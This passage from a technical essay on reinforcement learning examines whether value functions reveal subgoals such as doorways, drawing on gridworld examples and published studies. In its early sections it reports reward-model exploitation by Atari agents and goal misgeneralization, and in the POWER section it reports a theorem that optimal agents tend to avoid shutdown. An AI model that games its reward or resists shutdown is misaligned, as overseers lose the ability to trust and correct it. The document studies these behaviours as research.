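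The ladder fits their account of the effects of conflation better than their account of its origin. The frozen reward models came from the best of several runs, and only the setup in which a program made the comparisons seems to have had several runs. If so, the comparisons came from a program that had access to the score and did not predict what would happen next. Ibarz and colleagues offer another explanation. Their reward models matched the true rewards less well over short intervals, and in some games an agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

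Ibarz and colleagues' results with human judges are closer to what Theorem 2 describes. In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, but the reward model rewarded it as an end. The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in certain directions. This created what they call "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

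In these experiments, lasting exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen. While judges kept comparing examples of the agent's behaviour, they could mark down a new trick as soon as the agent began to use it often. Scores sometimes still fell for a while, especially when some of the comparisons contained errors. So a reward model that scores a means as an end can be corrected, as long as someone keeps watching the agent and recognises the problem.

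### Collecting keys for no reason

An agent can also pursue a means too far even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, and opening one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

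The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This delayed its reward, and it earned much less than in training. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys it was carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those too. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent picked them up more often than it opened chests.

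They call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. It can look very similar to the result of a wrong reward, but one can tell them apart by scoring the agent on the reward it was trained with. The Atari agent on the ladder does well by its learned reward and badly by the game's score, while the key collector does badly by its training reward. DeepMind (2020) defines *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The Atari agent fits this definition, but the key collector doesn't, because it fails to satisfy even the literal specification.

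The two problems need different remedies. Correcting the reward would help the agent on the ladder, but the key collector's reward is already correct, and it needs more varied training. The same would be true of an agent in the two rooms if the goal were in the right-hand room throughout training, the designer then moved it next to the start, and the agent still walked through the doorway. Its reward would be correct, but nothing in its training would have distinguished reaching the goal from going through the doorway.

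*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this ambiguity explicit in a newer version of the mazes, with 3 keys and 10 chests in one kind of level and 10 keys and 3 chests in the other. It compares the true reward with an alternative that rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with few keys, both rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, so training there gives little evidence about which is correct. In most levels with many keys, the alternative favours long detours to collect all the keys.

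The key collector's behaviour alone cannot show whether it wants keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents do, and say that finding a plausible one is enough for their purposes. During training, picking up a key nearly always brought the agent closer to a reward, and nothing taught it that a surplus key is worthless. It may simply have a poor estimate of what keys are worth in an unfamiliar maze. Longer experience would help to distinguish these explanations, as with the caching agent and the doorway, because more training in mazes with many keys should correct a poor estimate.

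Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing some goal. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, that the agent is trying to maximise some reward or that it follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. They tried the test on paths they generated on a 20-by-20 grid. When the paths led reliably to the goal's former location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. When the paths began with random moves and then followed a memorised route if they happened to cross it, the probability was 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, but it does not show whether the goal is a means or an end. It also quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

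### When the actor and the critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents learn both a value function, called the *critic*, and a policy, called the *actor*, which learns to choose actions using the critic's estimates. This let the researchers check whether an agent's values match its actions. They did so in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

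They first examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. We would expect this from a value function, since V* in the two rooms also peaks just before the reward.

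The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. If it had been following the critic's values, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

This disagreement between actor and critic counts against reading an agent's goals directly from its value function. Someone looking only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The disagreement appeared in one game, under conditions the agent had never encountered in training. In the training levels, moving right took the agent to the wall, so the values would have seemed an accurate guide to its goals. Agents like those of Ibarz and colleagues cannot have this disagreement because they choose actions directly from their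 Q-values and have no separate actor.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeats the original training with the coin always at the end. Its standard agent did slightly better than a baseline in the test levels, but the paper suggests that this may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It reports that a different agent, which kept learning in the test levels without information about reward, generalised correctly.

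More varied training might correct the critic without correcting the actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. The value function would then accurately reflect how to reach the reward, but not the goal the actor was pursuing.

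## What is a bottleneck state, and does its value reveal it?

Many designers who want to give an agent subgoals look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, which connect one part of an environment to another. Designers rarely read subgoals from the agent's value function. Researchers define bottlenecks in several ways, most of which don't involve reward or value.

### Removal, cuts and betweenness

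Under the strictest definition, which the removal test uses, a bottleneck lies on every route from the start to the goal. There are 9 × 12 = 108 ways to pair a cell in one room with a cell in the other, and every route between paired cells goes through the opening between (3,1) and (4,1). This definition doesn't allow for degrees, so if the designer made a second opening at the top of the wall, neither opening would count, even though every route between the rooms would still use one of them. In a corridor one cell wide, every cell between the two ends would count.

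A looser definition uses cuts. A *cut* is a set of moves whose removal splits the states into two parts, and a bottleneck lies at a cut that has few moves but leaves both parts large. In the two rooms, removing the single move from (3,1) to (4,1) separates the right room's 12 cells from the left room's 9. With a second opening, the cut would contain two moves, and both openings would count as bottlenecks.

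*Betweenness* measures how often a state lies on the way from somewhere to somewhere else. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, score a state v by the sum

B(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

over all pairs of other states s and t. Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s, t) is a weight for pairs that matter more. With equal weights, dividing by the number of pairs gives the share of shortest routes that pass through v.

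In the two rooms, (4,1) lies on 53% of the shortest routes between other cells and (3,1) on 51%. The next highest is (5,1) with 30%, while the corner cells (1,3) and (7,3) have about 1% each. Betweenness also varies along a corridor. In a nine-cell corridor, the middle cell lies between 16 of the 28 pairs of other cells, and the end cells lie between none.

### Comparing successes with failures

An agent can look for bottlenecks in its own history. *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) describes a method that sorts an agent's runs into successes and failures, then looks for states that are common in the successes but not in the failures. In the two rooms, every successful run from the start includes both sides of the opening, while many failed runs never leave the left room. The start is in every run, so it doesn't distinguish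 successes from failures. The goal is in every success and no failure, so a method of this kind has to exclude it.

Şimşek and Barto point out that an agent can't use the method until it has succeeded at least once, and usually needs many more successes. The method also misses bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal, such as a door to a third room.

### Finding the smallest cut

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, use all the transitions an agent has experienced, including those from failed runs. Their algorithm works as follows:

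1. It draws a graph with a node for every state the agent has visited and an arrow for every transition.
2. It gives the arrow from i to j a capacity equal to the share of visits to i after which the agent went to j.
3. It picks a source and a target, such as a cell in the left room and the goal, and finds the cut between them with the smallest total capacity.
4. It multiplies the numbers of states on the two sides and divides by the number of arrows in the cut. If the result is below a threshold, it rejects the cut.
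5. It takes the states just beyond the cut as subgoals, and uses the recorded experience to learn how to reach each one, with an artificial reward for arriving.

The score in step 4 rules out cuts that are small but useless. In the two rooms, the cut at the opening scores 9 × 12 / 1 = 108. Cutting off the start cell alone removes two moves and scores 1 × 20 / 2 = 10. The algorithm would choose (4,1) as the subgoal because it takes the cell on the far side of the cut.

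Menache and colleagues tested their method in a two-room maze where moves went in the intended direction 90% of the time. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent improved noticeably within 2 to 3 episodes and came close to the best performance within 20 to 30. They report that with McGovern and Barto's method, the agent took about 25 episodes to improve significantly in the same maze. Their own method needs fewer episodes to produce an improvement, but not necessarily less computing time, since they assume that computing resources are plentiful between episodes.

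A test with six rooms bears more directly on the subgoal thesis. It used a version of the algorithm that divides the states at each bottleneck and searches the parts separately. On average, this version found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode. The only reward was at the goal, so the agent had not yet received any reward from which to learn values, but it could already identify a useful subgoal.

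### Peaks of betweenness

Şimşek and Barto define subgoals as states with a higher betweenness than their immediate neighbours. In the two rooms, the only subgoal is (4,1), since its neighbour (3,1) has a slightly lower betweenness. In Şimşek and Barto's own two-room grid, the doorway is a separate cell in the wall, and the subgoals are the cells on either side of it.

Across 100 tasks, each with a randomly chosen goal, an agent given ready-made behaviours for reaching the peaks needed far fewer steps than one with only basic moves. Behaviours for reaching randomly chosen states sometimes helped too, but much less, so the choice of subgoals mattered.

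Betweenness also finds useful states where there is no small cut. In one of their grids, the penalty for leaving a square was 0.1 for some squares and only 0.001 for others. No walls separated the regions, so dividing the graph by its connections found no useful states, but betweenness peaked in two places where low-penalty routes met. In noughts and crosses, they gave weight only to paths that ended in a win, and the position with the highest betweenness gave the agent two ways to set up a fork, a double threat the opponent cannot block.

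Reward therefore affects the result in these two examples, through the costs of moves or the weights on paths, but the method still doesn't use a task's value function. It needs the complete graph, which is a serious limitation in a large environment. Şimşek and Barto also tried a version that needs less computation, which looks for peaks in many small graphs, each built from 1,000 steps of a random walk.

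### Directions through the rooms

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, find subgoals from the overall shape of the graph. The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix with one row and one column for each state. In its simplest form, each diagonal entry is the state's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for neighbouring states and 0 for the rest. Its eigenvectors are assignments of a number e(s) to every state that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ:

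Le = λe

For an assignment of unit length, λ is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers given to neighbouring states. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its assignment gives every state the same number. The next smallest belongs to the smoothest assignment that averages zero.

In the two rooms, this assignment has its opposite extremes at (1,3) and (7,3). The largest step between neighbours is across the opening, because only one pair of cells connects the rooms, so the eigenvector does show where the doorway is.

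But Machado and colleagues reward the agent for moving towards higher numbers instead of using the large step as a subgoal. The reward for a move from s to s′ is e(s′) − e(s), and the behaviour ends when the agent can gain no more. They call this option an *eigenoption*. Each eigenvector gives two eigenoptions, since the agent can also seek the lowest number. In the two rooms, the first pair leads to the far corners and passes through the doorway without stopping. The reward has the same form as undiscounted potential-based shaping, but it is the option's entire reward rather than an addition to another reward.

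In a grid of four rooms, the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway. Eigenoptions are directions across the state space, and only some lead to bottlenecks.

### Information that one task's values leave out

All four methods use the transition graph or a record of the agent's runs. None of them uses the value function of a single task, although Chris Drummond developed a method that detects doorways from abrupt changes in value across walls.

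Moving the goal from (6,3) to (2,3), one step from the start, shows why. The start's value rises from 0.430 to 1.0, and the doorway's rises from 0.656 to 0.810. The doorway's betweenness is still 51% because the floor hasn't changed, even though an agent at the start no longer has any reason to go to the doorway.

The doorway connects the rooms in the graph whatever the goal is. But a list of bottlenecks isn't a map of subgoals either, because an agent also needs a start and a goal to decide where to go.

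### Averaging over many goals

The doorway is more prominent in the values of many tasks taken together. Suppose each of the other 20 cells is the goal in turn, with a reward of 1 for entering it, and we average a cell's value over the 20 tasks:

| Cell | Value with the goal at (6,3) | Share of shortest routes through it | Average value over 20 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1), right of the opening | 0.729 | 53% | 0.829 |
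| (3,1), the doorway | 0.656 | 51% | 0.818 |
| (5,1) | 0.810 | 30% | 0.818 |
| (7,3), the far corner | 1.000 | 1% | 0.679 |
| (1,3), the start | 0.430 | 1% | 0.658 |

The right side of the opening now has the highest average of all 21 cells, and the doorway is tied for second. With one goal at (6,3), the doorway ranked twelfth. Someone who had the values for many tasks could therefore find the opening without looking at the graph.

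This works partly because the doorway is near the middle of the floor. Cells closer to other cells have higher averages, and (5,1), which no route has to use, has an average as high as the doorway's. Without the wall, the central cell (4,2) would have an average of 0.859, higher than any cell in the table, although an agent could easily walk round it. A high average value means that an agent can reach many goals quickly from a state, but not that it has to pass through that state.

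### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the average into a formal measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. In their setting, rewards belong to states and the agent goes on collecting them forever. They take a probability distribution D over reward functions R and define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V* is calculated separately for each reward function and E is the average over D. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being in s already. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

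For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can either stay or move to a second state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

POWER depends heavily on D. If D puts all the reward on the state that the agent can never leave, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what holds for most distributions. They group each distribution into a family with all the versions made by changing which states get which rewards. A statement such as "s has at least as much POWER as s′" holds for most distributions if, in every family, at least as many versions give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give it strictly less.

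They prove that this holds whenever the agent's options from s include a copy of its useful options from s′, with some states swapped. The proof pairs each assignment of rewards under which s′ has more POWER with one under which s has more, obtained by swapping those states. The exceptions therefore can't be in the majority.

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward in the long run. Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, where each outcome records how often the agent visits each state. Suppose that D₁ contains a copy of D₂ and that neither set shares states with any other outcome that could be best. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, the best outcome is at least as likely to be in D₁ as in D₂. For example, suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one place to settle and the right branch leads to a choice of two. Three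 different rewards can be assigned to these places in six ways, and the best place is on the right in four of them.

Turner and colleagues apply this mainly to shutdown. A switched-off agent has only one outcome left, while a running agent usually has many, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding shutdown when it can. This supports the idea that some intermediate conditions are useful for many ends.

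### Being on the way and having options

A bottleneck doesn't necessarily have high POWER, although Turner and colleagues mention bottlenecks as useful for many goals. They prove that if an agent can move either way between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For neighbouring cells in the two rooms, the difference is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of all 21 cells approaches the same value, provided no cell ends the episode. This includes the doorway, even though it is on the way to many other cells, because an agent that can always turn round has the same options everywhere.

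The two ideas differ more when the opening is one-way. Suppose the agent can cross only from left to right and can stand still in any cell. The doorway is still on every route to the right room. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an agent on the left can settle in the best of 21 cells and has a POWER of 21/22, or 0.955. After crossing, it can choose from only 12 cells and has a POWER of 12/13, or 0.923. Crossing therefore reduces its POWER, but the agent should still cross in 12 cases out of 21, because each of the 21 cells is equally likely to be the best.

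Turner and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch with an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few very large values can raise it. They also warn that the theorem describes where agents end up and not how they get there, which limits the conclusions it supports about intermediate states.

The results also assume optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further but leave that to future work. They also note that counting every relabelling equally is a strong assumption, since designers try to choose good rewards and some assignments are far more likely than others. If a designer has already put the reward at (6,3), knowing what most other rewards would favour does little to show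 how the agent should get there.

### Which subgoals people choose

People seem to choose bottlenecks as subgoals. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) first worked out which subgoals would be best for an agent that faces many tasks in the same environment. They ranked ways of dividing an environment into regions by how many attempts an agent would typically need to find the solution to a task. In a grid of rooms, the best division had its boundaries at the doorways and required an average of 685 attempts, while the worst of the four divisions they compared required 65,947.

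Learning to reach a doorway is an advantage because the agent can reuse that behaviour in every task that takes it out of the room. Like average value, this advantage depends on a collection of tasks, in this case the shortest routes between all pairs of states.

In one of four experiments, Solway and colleagues trained 10 undergraduates to navigate a network of two clusters joined by a single node, the bottleneck. The participants then had to name one node on the shortest path between two places in different clusters. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, which simulates the experiment, reports that they overwhelmingly named the bottleneck, and suggests that they planned the move between clusters first and filled in the details later.

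But the bottleneck was also the easiest correct answer, because it lies on every path between the clusters and a participant could name it without working out the rest of the route. That ease is a good reason to plan around the bottleneck, but it makes the choice weaker evidence that people pursue it as a goal while they travel.

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* tests more networks and finds that Solway and colleagues' theory fits people's choices less well than betweenness does. This is partly because the theory divides a network into regions, and it isn't always clear which state at a boundary is the subgoal. A model in which people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning also fits well. Participants preferred states close to many other states. *Learning to Decompose* reports that similar preferences emerge in neural networks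 that learn to find paths through graphs, so an agent may acquire them without a designer specifying any subgoals.

### When bottlenecks are poor subgoals

A bottleneck can be an excellent subgoal for planning but a poor one for exploring. Machado and colleagues measured the average number of steps an agent needs to get between two randomly chosen states when it chooses its behaviours at random. In the four rooms, this number was higher when the agent had options that led to doorways than when it had only basic moves. The agent kept travelling between doorways and rarely made enough basic moves in a row to reach the outer corners. A planner doesn't have this problem, because it can use the doorway options as shortcuts while still considering every other move.

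Eigenoptions did better once there were enough of them, but the first few also slowed exploration. When Machado and colleagues trained agents to get from one corner to the opposite one, 64 options gave the best results. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Solway and colleagues, whose simulated agent learned more slowly than a flat agent when its subgoals were the corners of the rooms. A few behaviours that all end in corners can trap an agent there, whereas many behaviours with different lengths and endpoints take it to many places.

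Some environments have no bottlenecks. In *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, Machado and Bowling (2016) tested a forerunner of eigenoptions on a ring of 4,096 states with no reward. The ring has no bottleneck because every state has the same betweenness, and removing one state leaves a route the other way round. The method still found behaviours that took the agent much further than random steps. It did this by looking for changes in what the agent observed and learning to reproduce them. Each round of new behaviours exposed the agent to changes it had not seen before, which gave it more behaviours to learn.

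## How can options be built from a value function?

Most methods for finding bottlenecks use a graph of the environment or a record of state visits. Others build options from value functions, either for the agent's own task or for many tasks at once. For each value-based method, the question is whether the subgoal was already in the value function or whether the extraction procedure added it.

### The parts of an option

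Sutton and colleagues introduced options in 1999 as a generalisation of ordinary actions. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, write the definition as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the *initiation set*, contains the states where the agent may start the option.
- π is the policy that the agent follows while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s.

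A doorway option in the two rooms could have an initiation set I of the eight cells in the left room other than (3,1), a policy π that follows a shortest route to (3,1), and a termination probability β that is 1 at (3,1) and 0 everywhere else. A single move is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

An option doesn't need a goal, but most methods for finding options give each one a subgoal. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes a subgoal as a test that a state either passes or fails. The same test can determine both when the option stops and what reward the agent gets in training. The agent gets 1 when it reaches a state that passes, which ends the option, and 0 until then. With this reward, the start has a value of 0.729 for the doorway option, because the doorway is four steps away. This value depends only on how quickly the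 agent can reach the doorway, so it is the same wherever the final goal is.

The agent also needs to know how useful the option is for its actual task. It can learn this as Q(s, o), the expected return from starting option o in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the option ends after K steps in state s′, and the agent has earned a discounted total of R on the way. The agent then updates its estimate:

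Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᴷ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

This is the temporal-difference rule with a stopping time in place of a single step. At the start, the doorway option has a value of 0.430, equal to V*, because it is the first part of an optimal route.

Once someone has specified the test, standard learning methods can supply the policy, the initiation set and both kinds of value, so the remaining problem is finding a good test.

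### Walls in the value function

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning by Composing Solutions of Automatically Identified Subtasks*, Chris Drummond gets subgoals from the value function of an ordinary task. His main example is a simulated robot that takes small steps in eight directions through connected rooms and earns a reward only at the goal. The value of a position falls exponentially with the distance the robot must travel from there to the goal. Values change abruptly across a wall, because the robot may have to travel far between two places that are close together on the floor.

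The method treats the values as an image and looks for edges in it:

1. It calculates how steeply the value changes at each point. The walls appear as ridges, and the method adds an artificial ridge around the outer boundary.
2. It places a small closed curve, which image-processing researchers call a *snake*, in the middle of a room. The curve spreads like a pool of mercury, with enough surface tension to stop it from running out through the doorways.
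3. When the curve reaches the ridges, it climbs to the top of them and settles into a polygon that traces the room.
4. The method looks along the polygon for places where the change in value is at a local minimum. These are the doorways. A doorway is an exit if the value rises on the way out of the room and an entrance if it rises on the way in.
5. The polygon becomes a small graph, with nodes for the corners, the doorways and the goal if it is in that room. After tracing every room, the method joins the graphs at their shared doorways.

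In the two rooms, the wall between columns 3 and 4 is the only inner boundary. These are the differences in value across it, for the usual goal and for a goal in the bottom right corner:

| | Goal at (6,3) | Goal at (7,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.369 | 0.066 |
| Row 2 | 0.220 | 0.073 |
| Row 1 (opening) | 0.073 | 0.081 |

With the usual goal, the method would find the doorway, because the difference is smallest at the opening. That difference, 0.073, is not unusual in itself, since moving from (4,1) to (5,1), in the open part of the right room, changes the value by 0.081. The doorway stands out only because the differences across the wall on either side of it are larger.

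With the goal at (7,1), there is no ridge. A shortest route can run along row 1 whether or not the floor has a wall, so every cell has the same value as it would on an open floor. The difference is now largest at the opening. If the agent could move diagonally, as Drummond's robot can, the wall would block some shortcuts and so change some of the values.

Even with the usual goal, the values alone aren't enough to identify the ridge. An agent at (3,3) needs five moves to reach (4,3), and the values of the two cells differ by exactly as much as they would after five ordinary steps along a best route. The difference looks like a jump only if one knows that the cells are side by side, which can be learned from the robot's coordinates but not from its moves. Drummond accepts that his approach assumes a predefined measure of which states are neighbours. So the value function provides the differences,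 and the procedure adds the floor plan on which they form a ridge and the idea that a gap in the ridge is a good place to aim for.

### Reusing the pieces

Drummond stores each room's part of the Q-values in a library, indexed by the room's graph. Many of these pieces remain useful when the goal moves. If the goal in the two rooms moves from (6,3) to (7,1), the method can keep the left room's piece and multiply it by 1/0.9. For the right room, it searches the library for a piece whose graph has a goal in a similar position, then rotates or stretches it to fit. The graph of rooms shows which pieces need replacing, whereas a caching agent cannot tell which half of its table is out of date.

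The robot concludes that the goal has moved after reaching the old location ten times in a row without finding it, then searches the rooms one at a time. Once the robot finds the new goal, the method uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to work backwards through the graph and fill in the Q-values room by room. These values don't have to be exact, because the robot uses them only as initial values and corrects them as it learns.

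In a new environment, the robot has to start learning before there are any ridges to trace, but the ridges appear early. In an example with two rooms, they were clear after about 3,000 steps of exploration, although the values took about 200,000 steps to settle.

Drummond compared the method with basic Q-learning, which started each new task with all its values at zero. He also tested both on a simulated robot arm with two joints, where obstacles take the place of walls. The table gives the approximate number of learning steps each method needed to get through its period of rapid improvement:

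| Task | Drummond's method | Q-learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rooms, goal moved | 3,000 | 120,000 | about 40 |
| Same arm and obstacles, goal moved | 2,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| New rooms | 12,000 | 54,000 | 4.5 |
| Arm with new obstacles | 4,400 | 68,000 | about 15 |

A robot that kept its old values after the goal moved did much worse than one that reset them to zero, because the old values drew it to the old goal. The robot that kept its values had not caught up after 300,000 steps, so Drummond estimates that his method learns more than 100 times faster than this robot.

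These figures exclude the training needed to learn the tasks in the library. Drummond also says a more sophisticated learner than basic Q-learning would reduce the speed-ups. He did not test reusing pieces of a policy or a model instead.

The method works best with clear walls and narrow openings. Small, varied penalties produce no ridges. As doorways get wider, the best way to cross one room depends more on where the robot is going next, so treating the rooms separately helps less. Long walls take longer to appear in the values, as do very short ones, because the robot seldom runs into them. In one run, the method misplaced a doorway because part of a wall had not yet appeared, which halved the speed-up. The curve also failed to trace narrower rooms reliably.

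A value function can also have a steep slope where there is no physical wall. In a well-known test problem, a car is too weak to drive straight up a steep hill and has to back up first to gain speed. Drummond plotted the car's values by position and speed and found that they had the same kind of steep slope.

### Deciding where to stop

A designer can also specify a subgoal by giving every state a payoff for stopping there. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (Ciosek and Silver, 2015) lists these payoffs in a *subgoal vector* G, in the same units as the reward. *Principled Option Learning in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) similarly describes subgoals as a function that the agent balances against the cost of reaching each state.

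In Ciosek and Silver's method, the agent stops in state s if G(s) is more than the return it expects from continuing, including the rewards on the way and the payoff where it eventually stops. Suppose G is 0.656 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. An agent in the left room goes to the doorway and stops. An agent at (4,1) could step back to the doorway for 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590, but it does better by going on to the goal, which is worth 0.729.

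If G is V* itself, stopping in any cell is worth V*(s). By the stopping-time version of the Bellman equation, going on is worth at most V*(s), and a best route achieves this. The agent is therefore indifferent between stopping and going on in every cell before the goal. This is a serious problem for the view that a value function is a map of subgoals, because V* gives the correct payoff for stopping anywhere but no reason to stop in one cell rather than another.

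Ciosek and Silver choose their subgoals by hand. In a taxi problem with 7,001 states, the subgoals are the pick-up points and the fuel pump. They first solve for each subgoal in a simplified version of the problem. For the taxi, this version keeps only its position. They then add the resulting behaviours to the ordinary actions and solve the full problem. The solution is exactly V* however bad the subgoals are, so the subgoals affect only the computing time. Adding the behaviours cut that time from 6.43 to 4.57 seconds for the taxi, and from 23.45 to 11.57 seconds for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs.

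Without the simplification, the taxi subgoals reduced the number of sweeps from 22 to 14 but increased the time from about 12 seconds to 78, because each sweep took much longer. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the subgoal helped only after its initiation set was restricted to states at most nine moves away.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a reason to stop in a particular place. While an option runs, the agent still earns the ordinary rewards of its task, and it gets a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature of the state is high. For feature i, the bonus is

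(w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

where xᵢ(s) is the strength of the feature in state s, wᵢ is its weight in the agent's current value estimate, and w̄ᵢ is the weight it has in the subtask. In the two rooms, the feature could be 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. If stopping in a cell is otherwise worth V*(s), even a tiny bonus at the doorway breaks the tie for an agent in the left room. The agent cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by waiting at the doorway, because the option ends there.

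The size of the bonus determines how much reward the agent will give up to reach the subgoal. Suppose entering (3,2) gives a reward of −0.2. An agent at (3,3) can reach the doorway in two moves by going through that cell, or in four by going around it. If stopping at the doorway has a value of 0.656, the direct route is worth 0.331 and the detour 0.430. A bonus that raises the doorway's value above about 1.3 makes the direct route better.

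Sutton, Machado and colleagues found the same effect in their own two-room grid with bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Very large weights produced options that closely followed the shortest path and largely ignored the reward. Options with a weight of 1 made planning much faster than those with a weight of 100, and a weight of 10 kept this advantage. The value function therefore helps determine how the agent should reach the subgoal once the choice of feature has defined it.

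### Chains of options

Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, create subgoals one at a time, working backward from the goal. The agent first learns an option for reaching the goal, then learns from which states this option succeeds. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a starting state counts as a success if the agent gets from there to the goal within a time limit, and as a failure otherwise. The successful states form the option's initiation set, which becomes the subgoal of the next option. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the agent keeps adding options until one can begin at the task's start state.

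With a limit of five moves in the two rooms, the first option works from the whole right room and from the doorway cell. The second option has to reach this region, and the doorway is the nearest cell in it, four moves from the start. These two options therefore connect the start to the goal, and the agent switches from the second to the first at the doorway. With a limit of four moves, the first region ends at (4,1), which is five moves from the start, so the agent needs a third option. With a limit of three, the agent switches options three and six moves from the start, at ordinary cells, one in each room.

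The edges of these regions are contour lines of V*. With a limit of five moves, the first region contains every cell worth at least 0.656. The value function determines the shape of each possible region, and the time limit determines which one becomes a subgoal. In a more realistic environment, there might be a better reason than the time limit for an edge to fall at a narrow doorway, since an option that has to go through the doorway fails more often.

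Konidaris and Barto designed skill chaining for environments with continuous states, where an agent may never reach the same state twice, so a region is a more practical target than a point. They report that it improved performance in a challenging environment of this kind. Its main drawback is that the agent has to find the goal without any options before it can learn its first option.

### One value function for many goals

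A *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), gives the value of being in state s when the goal is to reach g. For the two rooms, it would be a table with 21 × 20, or 420, entries, one for each ordered pair of different cells. In larger environments, a single neural network can approximate the values for many goals.

If every move has a certain outcome and the only reward is 1 for entering the goal, V(s, g) encodes distance, because a cell d steps from the goal is worth γ to the power d − 1. Let d(s, g) be the length of the shortest route from s to g. A state w lies on a shortest route exactly when

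d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g)

If w is on a shortest route to g, the parts before and after w must also be as short as possible, so their lengths add up to the length of the whole route. Conversely, if the shortest distances to w and from w to g add up to the shortest distance to g, the agent can go through w without travelling further than necessary. For any other w, the sum is larger.

In terms of values, the equality becomes γV(s, w)V(w, g) = V(s, g). The left-hand side is w's value discounted for the steps needed to reach it. The same correction ruled out (7,3) as an intermediate target, but it required distances that V* for a single goal doesn't contain. An agent with V(s, g) can make the correction from values alone.

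The equality still doesn't distinguish the doorway from other cells on best routes, but the full table can. Two cells are one move apart exactly when the value of one is 1.0 with the other as the goal. The entry for going from (3,3) to (4,3), for example, is 0.656, but would be 1.0 without the wall. Anyone with the table can therefore draw the floor plan, block the doorway and repeat the removal test. In this simple setting, the bottlenecks can be found from the values for all goals together, even though the values for a single goal may not show the wall.

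### Splitting a route at its middle

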